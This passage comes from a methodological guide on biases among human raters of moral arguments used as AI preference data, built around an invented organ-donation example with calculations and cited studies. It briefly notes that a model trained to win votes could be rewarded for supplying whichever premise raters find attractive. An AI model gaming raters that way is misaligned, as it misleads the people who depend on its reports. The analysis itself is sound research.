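The gap can also disappear because raters get bored. If they started choosing at random, A would win half the time under both notes, and the status quo bias would seem to be gone. Including a few comparisons in which one answer is plainly better would reveal random choices.

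### Separating the status quo from everything else

Suppose that A, without its normative premise, wins 64% of its comparisons with B when raters read that opt-in is current, and 52% when they read that opt-out is. These figures are also invented. To find out how much the current arrangement contributes, convert each percentage into log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's share:

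ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.575

ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.080

In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are simply A's score minus B's. Assume that being current adds the same amount, s, to whichever option is current, and write m for A's lead on its merits. Then

m + s = 0.575

m − s = 0.080

Adding the equations and halving gives m = 0.328, and subtracting and halving gives s = 0.248. Without the status quo term, A's log-odds are 0.328, so A would win about 58% of comparisons.

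A simple average of 64 and 52 also gives 58. The two methods differ more when the votes are lopsided. If A's merits gave it a lead of 2.2, the same status quo term of 0.248 would produce a gap of about 4.5 points, between 92% and 87.5%. A remedy that made A much more popular could therefore shrink the gap in points without weakening the bias, so developers should report both the gap and the status quo term.

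Calling m "merit" overstates what it measures, because m includes everything that the note doesn't change. Some raters may prefer A because it is short, or because they are impressed by what hospitals abroad do. So 58% is an estimate of the vote without status quo bias, but raters free of every bias might choose A much less often.

The estimate also assumes that a neutral version would fall between the other two, but in the ballot experiment it came out above both. Across the five questions, 70% of people supported a right when it would be new, 76% when it already existed, and 78% when the wording was neutral. The calculation above would put neutral support at about 73%. The neutral questions differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that status quo effects are lopsided, but it is a good reason to measure a neutral version instead of calculating it.

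Leaving out the background note wouldn't make the comparison neutral, because raters would probably think of the policy where they live. Research on Robert Nozick's experience machine offers a better model. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and asked whether they would plug in. Most people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking philosophy students to imagine that they were already plugged in and could leave. In one version, only 13% chose reality. Dan Weijers then tried to remove the status quo by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine. For organ donation, the equivalent might be a new region formed by merging one that had opt-in hospitals with one that had opt-out hospitals.

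### When the swap changes the facts

The gap measures bias only if the swap changes no morally relevant fact. *Experience machine experiments* reports that the philosopher Basil Smith raised this problem with the experience machine studies. People may want to keep the relationships they already have, which is a sensible reason to stay where they are. Defenders of the status quo make similar points about policies, and switching to a new donation policy has costs that keeping the old one avoids. To equalise those costs, the background note could add that the region must replace its donor register and inform the public next year, whichever policy it chooses.

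A less obvious problem with organ donation is that people draw conclusions about the supply of organs from the policy in force. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, randomly assigned 1,721 people in Austria and Germany to read about an opt-in or an opt-out system in which either 15% or 85% of people were registered donors. Under opt-in, the higher registration rate clearly strengthened people's belief that there were enough organs (by 0.36 points on the rating scale). Changing only the policy, with registration at 15%, had a smaller effect (0.13 points) that could have been due to chance.

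A rater who knows only that opt-out is current may therefore assume that most people are registered and that the policy has fixed the shortage. Voting for B would be a reasonable response to that factual mistake, but it would show up in the swap as status quo bias. Güntürkün and colleagues' design suggests solving this by stating the same registration rate in both notes.

Some facts are harder to hold fixed. *The meaning of default options for potential organ donors* (Davidai, Gilovich and Ross, 2012) presents evidence that people attach very different meanings to donating under opt-in and opt-out. A rater might also think that silence counts as consent where everyone has lived with opt-out for years, but not where the government has yet to introduce it. That rater has a moral reason to judge B differently under the two notes, and adding more about registration rates would not remove it.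 Running the swap on other questions too, such as how a school should allocate places, would show whether the gap depends on something specific to organ donation.

Errors that are the same under both notes do less harm. Güntürkün and colleagues also compared countries that switched to opt-out with countries that kept opt-in. The switch produced no statistically significant average increase in deceased donors and was followed by a 29% fall in living donors. A rater who knows this may doubt B's claim that opt-out saves more lives, but will have the same doubt whichever policy is current. This doubt lowers B's share of the vote but doesn't necessarily create a gap.

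Developers can check the assumption by asking raters what they believe about the facts. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, a survey experiment with Americans, a status quo framing led people to rate a vaccine pass as more important and, on four of five statements, less unfair. The framing had no detectable effect on whether they thought a pass would be easy to forge or would lead more people to get vaccinated. Developers can look for roughly this pattern, where the moral judgement changes but the factual beliefs don't, although people may hold beliefs that the survey doesn't ask about.

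Raters may also ignore the information in the note. In Weijers's study, 34% of the people who refused the experience machine seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Before raters choose, a developer could have them identify the current policy, as Xiao and colleagues did with their participants, and repeat the registration rate.

Real laws can interfere too, since a rater may live under opt-in while reading that opt-out is current. For the same reason, Barber and colleagues repeated their analysis using only answers from people whose state law matched the wording they saw. The difference between the "new right" and "existing right" versions grew from about 6 points to about 9, after adjusting for characteristics such as education and politics. But this check partly loses the benefit of random assignment, because the people who saw each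 wording now came from different states. Setting the question in a fictional region avoids the mismatch and keeps random assignment intact, if raters accept the fiction.

### Comparing a remedy with ordinary rating

To test a remedy, a developer should randomly assign half the raters to use it and half to rate as usual, then randomly split each half between the two background notes. Comparing ratings from before and after the remedy was introduced would be weaker, because the raters or the questions might also have changed. Each of the four groups should see A first half the time, since position can affect choices too. The raters who don't use the remedy should do an unrelated task of similar length, in case any extra work makes people more careful. The developer should also count everyone who drops out, because a tedious remedy might drive away the raters who most need it.

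Suppose that ordinary raters have the 12-point gap from the example, and that the developer wants to know whether a remedy cuts it to 6 points, say to 61% and 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no change. For independent judgements, the number needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.64 × 0.36 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.61 × 0.39 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.06²

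The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the four cells, and 0.06 is the change in the gap. The result is about 2,100 judgements per cell, or 8,400 in total.

Detecting the original 12-point gap takes about 260 judgements under each note. Detecting the change from a remedy takes many more, because the change is half as large as the gap, which multiplies the requirement by four, and because comparing two gaps involves twice as much random variation as measuring one. A small pilot may therefore be enough to show that raters are biased but far too small to show that a remedy helped.

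In practice, each rater judges many items, and one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each rater stays in one cell and makes k judgements with an average correlation of ρ, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each cell needs about 4,100 judgements and the developer needs roughly 820 raters in total. Fewer raters are needed if each one sees some questions where the existing policy favours A's side and others where it favours B's, because a general liking for one style of argument then largely cancels out. The test still needs many different questions, since 8,400 votes on organ donation would be little evidence about arguments on other subjects.

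### Agreement, confidence and deliberation

Developers often check labels by measuring how often raters agree, but a shared bias increases agreement. With the invented figures above, two randomly chosen raters who see the same note make the same choice 54% of the time when opt-in is current (0.64² + 0.36²) and 50% of the time when opt-out is. If a remedy backfired and A won 80% of the time when opt-in is current and 30% when opt-out is, the gap would grow from 12 points to 50, and agreement would rise to 68% and 58%.

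Confidence has a similar weakness. A rater who thinks that opt-in follows from the nature of a gift may find the choice between A and B easy and feel sure of the answer. Training can also make raters more confident, whether or not it teaches them to notice a missing premise.

Raters may deliberate for longer without becoming less biased. Blanchar and Eidelman found that people look for information to scrutinise the alternative to the status quo, so a rater might use an extra five minutes to find faults in B. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant answers with answers after reasoning in five families of language models. Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of the moral verdicts, and in every family it changed the ethical framework the model named as its basis more often than the verdict. For GPT-5.5, the verdict changed in 6% of scenarios and the framework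 in 11%. Raters who write longer justifications may likewise give different reasons for the same votes, so a developer would still need to run the swap to find out whether the bias had fallen.

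## Counterbalancing the order of presentation

Raters have to read one argument before the other, and the order may affect which one they vote for. Earlier pairs in a session may also change how raters judge later ones, and raters may judge arguments about donation policies differently after saying which policy they favour. Counterbalancing means showing each item equally often in each position, so that position effects cancel in the average. It takes little effort to set up and adds no work for raters, but it doesn't help them notice a missing premise.

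### Which argument comes first

In the invented example, A without its normative premise wins 64% of its comparisons when raters read that opt-in is current, which is 0.575 in log-odds. Suppose that coming first adds 0.2 to A's log-odds and coming second takes 0.2 away. Then A wins

logistic(0.575 + 0.2) = 68.5% when it comes first

logistic(0.575 − 0.2) = 59.3% when it comes second

If half the raters see each order, A's average is again about 64%. When opt-out is the status quo, the same position effect gives 57.0% and 47.0%, which average to the original 52%. The status quo term is 0.248 in either position, so counterbalancing removes the position effect but leaves the status quo bias unchanged.

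A fixed layout could badly distort the measurement. A page designer might well show the argument for the current policy first. Argument A would then come first for raters who read that opt-in is current and second for the others. It would win 68.5% in the first group and 47.0% in the second, so the developer would report a gap of 21.5 points when the real one is 12. If the page showed the argument for change first, the figures would be 59.3% and 57.0%, and the bias would seem almost gone.

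Random assignment prevents both mistakes. For each version of the background note, the labelling software should pick at random which argument a rater sees first. To give each order to exactly the same number of raters, it can assign the orders in shuffled batches, with two of each order in every batch of four raters.

Developers can measure the position effect by having a rater judge the same pair again later with the positions swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a test in which people judged 15 pairs of AI outputs for each instruction and the same 15 reversed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI evaluators, repeated 10% of its pairs this way and found that people were more than 90% consistent on average.

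The remaining inconsistency doesn't necessarily come from position, because people also change their answers when the order stays the same. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI answers. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about a fifth of the time. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

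The direction of the changed answers is more informative than their number. Some raters will choose whichever argument comes first both times, and others will choose whichever comes second both times. Random wavering produces equal numbers of each, while a position effect makes one more common. In the example, if raters judged afresh each time, 27.9% would choose the first argument twice and 18.7% would choose the second argument twice. This 9.2-point difference equals the difference between 68.5% and 59.3%. The total share of changed answers would be 46.6%, barely above the 46.1% expected with no position effect.

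Position seems to matter little when people compare AI answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with randomised positions, in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. Three language models judging the same pairs all favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. People could still have opposite position biases that cancel out in the average.

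Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that people preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% of tasks versus 36.5%, with the rest tied). The answer people read last may have made a stronger impression. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomizing the order would have ruled out that explanation.

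Even after counterbalancing, the stronger a judge's position habit, the closer the averages move to 50%, because a judge that always picks the first text gives every text a score of 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts and saw every pair in both orders. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. If coming first added 2 to A's log-odds instead of 0.2, and coming second subtracted 2, A's averages under the two notes would be about 56% and 51%. The 12-point gap would shrink to about 5 points, although the status quo term would still be 0.248. Developers who use language models as raters should therefore calculate the status quo term separately for each position before averaging.

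### What raters saw earlier in the session

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found evidence in three crowdsourced datasets that labelling one item can shift the next label either towards the previous one or away from it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes one annotator's experience of tending to give texts lower scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. A rater who has just read three arguments with glaring leaps might likewise let a subtler leap pass.

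Moral judgements can depend on order too, even those of experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in varying orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In two of the dilemmas, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a person into its path.

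Among philosophers, 73% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they saw Push first, but only 54% did when they saw Switch first. For people outside academia, the figures were 68% and 53%. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who had a PhD and reported competence in ethics. The order mainly affected ratings of the switch, which people tended to condemn if they had just condemned the push. People who had just accepted the switch still condemned the push.

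Order also changed the general principles that philosophers endorsed. After presenting all the dilemmas, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect. Answering "worse" means endorsing the doctrine of the double effect, a well-known justification for treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

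70% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of dilemmas favoured it, compared with 28% when the order of both pairs worked against it. For ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had read every dilemma before they were asked about the doctrine, so a difference in information can't explain the result. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers let the order shape their judgements of the cases and then chose a principle to fit those judgements.

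The order of the dilemmas did not affect which principles non-philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect an abstract question with dilemmas they had read much earlier. Most raters aren't philosophers either, but a rater who reads a moral argument sees the principle and the case together, so the connection is harder to miss.

Later studies have confirmed the finding about philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. A 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that familiarity with the dilemmas gave no protection. Not every moral task is sensitive to order, though. In the experiments in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), order had no detectable effect on people's moral evaluations in either of two conditions, though it affected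 GPT-4o's in one.

The simplest precaution is to give each rater a fresh random order, as the Estonian project did. If everyone saw the same order, the third pair would affect everyone's judgement of the fourth, and hiring more raters wouldn't average the effect away. When there are only a few topics, a Latin square gives exact balance. This is a grid in which every topic appears once in each row and once in each column. The developer randomly divides the raters into equal groups and gives each group one row:

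| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organ donation | School places | Road tolls | Library fines |
| 2 | School places | Library fines | Organ donation | Road tolls |
| 3 | Library fines | Road tolls | School places | Organ donation |
| 4 | Road tolls | Organ donation | Library fines | School places |

This particular square also has every topic directly follow each of the others exactly once, which an ordinary Latin square doesn't guarantee.

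Another approach is to give all raters the same starting point. Toker, Sarne and Schler had annotators of product reviews begin with a small, carefully chosen set, which reduced the influence of early items on later scores. How well this worked depended on which reviews they chose. Choosing the set would also require care with moral arguments, because an opening set full of bad arguments for existing policies could teach raters to distrust existing policies.

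A developer could test for this by adapting the design of *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, and the first three figures were randomly assigned to be either all correct or all wrong. Similarly, the first three arguments in a rating session could either all contain a leap or all be free of one.

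### Whether raters give their own verdict first

Raters might have to say on the labelling page which donation policy they favour before they see A and B. Someone who has just committed to opt-in may look for reasons to prefer A, or feel inconsistent choosing B.

Question order could matter even when people judge a single short text. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested how the design of a labelling task affects models trained on the labels. Annotators decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language, and one group answered in the reverse order. People who have already called a tweet offensive may feel less need to also call it hateful.

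Developers have used opposite orders. Wang and colleagues had raters score each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness before choosing between them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared AI-generated speech in Indian languages, had raters choose first. It locked their choice before showing the detailed questions, so that they couldn't change it to match their answers to those questions.

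Locking the choice keeps the detailed questions from changing it, but the choice can still influence the answers to those questions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps, and some wrote justifications based on the answer they had rejected. Wu also describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. Asking raters why they chose an answer would therefore probably not reveal an order effect.

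To test whether stating a view early affects ratings, a developer can randomly assign half the raters to state their own view before reading the arguments and half to state it afterwards, and then compare the status quo terms. Averaging the two groups makes little sense here. Although every argument has to appear somewhere on the page, raters don't have to state their view first, so the developer can use whichever order produces less bias. If raters will see several pairs about organ donation, the question about their own view should come after the last pair.

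Survey researchers face the same choices about question order. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting preference data is partly a form of survey research. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including how developers define the population of raters and whether the questions measure what they are meant to. Their analysis focuses on how developers select and instruct raters.

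Instructions also create an order effect that shuffling can't balance, because every rater reads them first. If the instructions illustrate good reasoning with a defence of opt-in, all raters start from that example. Examples from unrelated topics would avoid the problem.

### What averaging leaves in the labels

Suppose 1,000 raters judge A and B in each order. A gets about 685 votes when it comes first and 593 when it comes second. The developer can calculate that position made a difference of 92 votes but can't tell which raters it swayed, so every label enters the dataset as the rater gave it. Wu notes that the usual approach assumes one label per pair is enough. A pair with only one label is shown in only one order, so position errors can cancel only across the whole dataset.

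Swapping the answers after raters have voted doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues trained a kind of reward model that reads both answers together. They added copies of the training examples with the answers swapped and the labels updated to match, which discourages the model from favouring a position. But if a rater chose A only because it came first, the swapped copy shows A winning from second place, which makes the vote look like a judgement of A's quality.

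Counterbalancing can't remove a bias attached to an argument's content, because the content moves with the argument. A's appeal to what most hospitals do is just as tempting on the right of the screen as on the left. Even with perfectly balanced positions, A still gets about 64% of the votes when opt-in is current, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score A above B.

### When order effects do not cancel

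The calculation so far assumes that coming first helps A as much as it helps B. This assumption can fail if reading one argument changes how raters understand the other. B includes an explicit premise that hospitals ought to use whichever policy saves more lives. A rater who has just read this may look for a similar premise in A and notice that it is missing. Reading A first doesn't help raters judge B in the same way.

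Suppose that, for this reason, A wins 64% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average of 57% mixes raters who missed the gap with raters who saw it. The 50% may be the better estimate of A's quality, since those raters knew about the gap. A developer can check this explanation by rerunning the comparison with the version of A that states its normative premise. If A then does equally well in both positions, the contrast with B probably caused the drop.

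The same problem can arise between topics. If raters first judge a pair about whether companies may share customers' data unless the customers object, and they reject assumed consent there, they might also reject it for organs when they judge A and B. Seeing the topics in the other order might not affect their judgments, so the influence would be one-way, like that of Push on Switch. A Latin square would ensure that equal numbers of raters saw each order, but the average for organ donation would still include the influence of the data question.

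One solution is to analyse separately each rater's judgement of the first pair they see, since no earlier pair can have influenced it. If each rater judges 20 pairs, this uses only a twentieth of the data. About 520 raters who all began with organ donation would be enough to detect the original 12-point gap, but it would take about 8,400 to test whether a remedy had halved the gap.

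## Requiring raters to state the normative premise

Even if a developer balances the order of Arguments A and B, a rater can still miss that A leaves out its normative premise. A more direct remedy is to have someone write that premise down so that the rater judges it before voting. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, though rarely on moral arguments. Their results suggest that stating the premise can help, but that people looking for a missing premise sometimes identify the wrong one.

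### The five steps

For each argument, the rater would:

1. mark the conclusion;
2. list the factual premises;
3. write the weakest value premise that would connect those facts to the conclusion, or copy it if the argument already states one;
4. judge that premise on its own;
5. rate the argument.

Even the first step, identifying the argument's claim, is harder than it looks. In a 2007 study by Britt and colleagues, university students rated how far they agreed with an argument and then immediately tried to recall its claim, and about a quarter of them got it wrong.

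Here is how a rater might fill in the steps for the donation pair:

| Step | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Opt-in is right. | Hospitals here ought to use opt-out. |
| Facts | Nearly every hospital here uses opt-in. | Opt-out would save more lives. Anyone could still refuse. |
| Value premise | Written by the rater: a donation policy is right if nearly every hospital in the region uses it. | Copied: hospitals ought to use whichever policy saves more lives, so long as people remain free to refuse. |
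| Judgement of the premise | Implausible, because opt-out would become right if the hospitals switched. | Plausible, but not to someone who thinks that silence isn't consent. |
| Rating | Low | Higher, if the facts are right |

In the third step, the weakest premise is the one that commits the author to the least. "Whatever most people do is right" would also fill the gap in A, but it would commit the author to defending every popular habit. Raters should look for the weakest premise that would also settle at least one other case, because the weakest premise of all would only repeat the argument in "if-then" form. They can then judge the premise by applying it to that other case, as in the table, where the other case is one in which the hospitals had switched.

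Looking up more facts won't settle the fourth step. Spizzirri calls the missing sentence a normative bridge premise and, following Hume, holds that no further facts can establish it. Two careful raters may therefore disagree about B's premise. The developer should store each rater's judgement of the premise with their vote, to distinguish raters who rejected B over consent from those who missed the gap in A.

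The judgement of the value premise also limits the final rating. If an argument needs all its premises, it can't support its conclusion more strongly than its least believable premise allows. If a rater is 95% sure that nearly every hospital uses opt-in but gives A's value premise only a 10% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is at most 10%. If the rater gives B's claim about saving lives 70% and its value premise 80%, the chance that both are right is at most 70%, and 56% if the two are independent. Giovannelli and Kent built a similar cap into their AI debates, where no claim could be stronger than the weakest thing it depended on. Opt-in might still be right for reasons not given in A, so a low rating for A isn't a verdict against opt-in.

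The procedure should also lead raters to scrutinize A and B more evenly. Suspicious readers can already attack B's stated premise, and they can attack A's too once someone has written it out. This should weaken existence bias. It may do little about status quo bias, because a rater who likes opt-in can still vote for A after finding its premise absurd.

### Evidence from teaching people about warrants

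Researchers who study argument often call the principle that connects a reason to a claim a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (2021) cites earlier research in which identifying warrants helped people understand arguments and students write better ones.

However, the benefit is uneven. In *How to improve argumentation comprehension in university students*, von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2019) used a computer program to train students to identify the parts of everyday arguments. They tested the students before the training, after it and again four weeks later. The training did not help all students or improve performance on every type of argument. It helped most with complex arguments that had a less typical structure, and with recognising how the parts of an argument relate, which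 includes finding the warrant. High-achieving students gained the most. If raters respond in the same way, the procedure will give the least help to weaker raters, who need it most, so a developer should check the results separately for stronger and weaker raters.

A short course may produce some lasting improvement. Wertgen, Münchow and colleagues (2025), in *Lasting benefits of a web‑based training in understanding informal arguments*, gave university students a 45-minute online session and compared them with a control group that did another activity. Of the 100 students, 88 completed the test after training but only 31 completed the follow-up several weeks later. The students had volunteered, and those who came back were probably keener than the rest, so the lasting benefit may be smaller for paid raters.

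Both courses aimed to improve scientific literacy. In a scientific argument, the missing premise is usually another factual claim, such as that a sample represents the population. Practice at finding such premises might help students find missing value judgments, but neither study tested moral arguments. Students could also understand an argument's structure without judging the argument well. For example, a student could correctly identify A's warrant as "what most hospitals do is right" and see nothing wrong with it.

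The Italian campaign slogans are closer to the rating task because voters resisted the implied claims when they saw them stated openly. The comparison doesn't show whether voters would also have resisted a reasonable claim they had never seen put so bluntly.

### Who should write the premise

Raters who write the normative premise themselves have to look for it. But different raters will write different premises, and so end up judging different arguments. One might write A's premise as "whatever most hospitals do is right" and another as "hospitals usually know best". If the first votes against A and the second votes for it, they may not disagree about any principle.

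The AI model that wrote the argument could easily add the premise, but what it adds may not reflect how it produced the argument. If training rewards the model for winning votes, it will also reward the model for adding whichever premise raters find attractive.

Models seem able to identify many of the relevant moral considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. When three leading models wrote their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Their ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72% against the philosophers' lists. Asking a model for considerations separately therefore brings out points that its answers omit.

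On another 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the lists of 11 models and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. But listing many relevant considerations is easier than stating the one premise that a particular argument needs.

A further concern is that models can make logical errors about duties and permissions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on simple inferences of this kind. For example, if you are obliged to answer a question, then you are permitted to answer it. It follows that if you are not permitted to answer, you are not obliged to. Even the best models tested were often inconsistent on such pairs. The models also tended to make mistakes when a conclusion conflicted with common sense, as people do. A model with this weakness might fail to detect a gap in an argument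 for opt-in because the conclusion is familiar. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a developer should check before relying on one to write premises.

A third party who neither wrote the argument nor votes on it can give all raters the same premise, but the quality of such premises varies. In *Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (2021), annotators used a template to spell out how a premise supports a claim, and produced at least one explanation for 79.6% of the premise-claim pairs. Three experts reviewed 100 explanations that had passed an earlier quality filter and judged only 45 to be of high quality, though their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for their quality scores). A template built on causal links also suits missing facts better than missing values, because it could express how opt-out leads to more transplants but not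 why hospitals ought to care.

*A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* reports the more encouraging finding that people without expertise can write good warrants cheaply. It also notes that in an earlier attempt to collect warrants from non-experts, it was hard to identify patterns among the incorrect warrants.

For large datasets, it is probably most practical for one person to write the premise, a second to check it, and the raters to judge it. The premise should appear in a note beside the argument, because if it were inserted into the text, raters might credit A for stating a premise that it leaves out. The developer would then store the vote with A's original wording, so that the reward model learns from what the AI wrote.

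### How experts score objections

People can judge moral arguments in some detail without first agreeing about morality. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 objections to arguments in 442 texts, on questions that people have no agreed way to settle, including ones in ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Language models wrote about half of the objections. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and five other people supplied the rest. A rating took 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts were short.

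Raters gave each objection several scores from 0 to 1. Three of them matter most here:

- **Centrality** is how badly the argument would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the objection succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness** is the proportion of the objection that is true.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives roughly the share of the argument that the objection refutes. An objection that completely refutes a side remark might score 1 for strength but 0.1 for centrality, for a product of 0.1. An objection that targets an essential premise but does nothing to refute it scores 1 for centrality and 0 for strength, so its product is 0.

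These scores help to separate an is-ought leap from a harmless omission. The objection that the value premise is unstated is equally central to Argument A and to the argument that opt-out would save forty lives at no cost, because neither conclusion follows without such a premise. But the scoring guide used by Cooper and colleagues gives low strength to an objection that merely calls a claim unjustified, unless the claim is obviously suspect. The objection is therefore strong against A, whose missing premise is suspect, and weak against the other argument, whose missing premise hardly anyone would dispute.

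Cooper and colleagues also tested how much discussion could increase agreement between raters. Four raters independently scored 52 objections, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings and some time exchanging written comments. Their instructions were not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On the objections that all six had scored, each rater's initial scores differed from the final group average by between 0.064 and 0.149, on a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1. After discussion, the range was 0.044 to 0.065. The raters agreed more closely, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate, since the average was made up of their own final scores.

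Most large disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or had different views about how much detail an objection needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This is encouraging for a procedure that asks raters to judge A's reasoning separately from opt-in.

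Three disagreements remained large. One was over an argument that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary, and the objection that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters' overall scores for the objection ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the argument had already taken that right into account. The same dispute could arise over B, because raters may disagree about whether its premise that people must remain free to refuse already answers an objection about consent.

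Discussion on this scale would take too much time for ordinary labelling, since the meetings alone took about nine minutes per objection and involved several people. A developer could instead use such discussions to settle the premises for a small set of test items.

### The "ought" in the wrong premise

One argument in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
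2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. One objection in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so anyone could check it by asking her. But nobody could confirm the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, without finding out whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise implies that if Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts gave scores of 0.95, 1 and 1 to another objection containing this point.

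Both objections attacked the essential step, so all three experts gave both full marks for centrality, but the objections differed in strength. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the first premise describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as if the argument had asserted it. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest errors on the dataset. A later model, GPT-5, came closest to the experts' scores overall, but hurried human raters could easily make the same mistake as Claude Opus 4.

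An everyday version is "Most doctors believe that hospitals ought to use opt-in, so hospitals ought to use opt-in." The premise contains the word "ought", but it only reports what doctors believe. The missing premise is that hospitals ought to do whatever most doctors believe they ought to do. A rater who only checks whether "ought" appears before the conclusion would miss this leap. Such a rater would also miss normative premises that don't use the word, such as "taking organs without asking is theft".

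Logicians have constructed other puzzles that pass from "is" to "ought". Arthur Prior published a famous type in 1960, which can be adapted to the donation example:

- Nearly every hospital here uses opt-in. Therefore, either nearly every hospital here uses opt-in or everyone ought to donate a kidney.

This is valid, because adding "or" and any other claim to a true statement gives another true statement. One reply is that the conclusion isn't really moral. But if the "either-or" sentence isn't moral, it can serve as a factual premise in a second argument:

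- Either nearly every hospital here uses opt-in or everyone ought to donate a kidney. It is not the case that nearly every hospital here uses opt-in. Therefore, everyone ought to donate a kidney.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is plainly moral. So the simplest version of Hume's Law fails for one of the two arguments, whether or not the "either-or" sentence counts as moral. Neither argument gives anyone a reason to donate a kidney. The first doesn't conclude that anyone should, and hardly anyone would accept the first premise of the second without already believing in the obligation. A rater who follows the third and fourth steps of the procedure reaches the same result. They ask what connects the facts to the obligation, find the "either-or" sentence and see no reason to believe it.

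The philosopher John Searle proposed a more natural counterexample in 1964. He argued that someone who promises to pay five dollars ought to pay it, and that this follows from what promising is. He was attacking the thesis, quoted in Antony Flew's reply *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, that descriptive statements entail an evaluative one only if an evaluative premise is added. A rater doesn't need to decide whether "people ought to keep their promises" is an extra premise or part of the meaning of "promise". Hardly anyone rejects the premise in ordinary cases, so an argument that leaves it out deserves no penalty.

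### Four ways to get the premise wrong

A rater who dislikes an argument may attribute a foolish principle to it. Suppose an author argues that opt-in is probably worth keeping because it survived two public inquiries. A hostile rater might write "anything old is good" as the premise and reject the argument for depending on it, although the argument doesn't need such a sweeping premise. Instructions should remind raters that when an author claims only that a conclusion is probable, the premise need only make it probable. A second person could also check whether a reasonable supporter of the argument would accept the premise as written.

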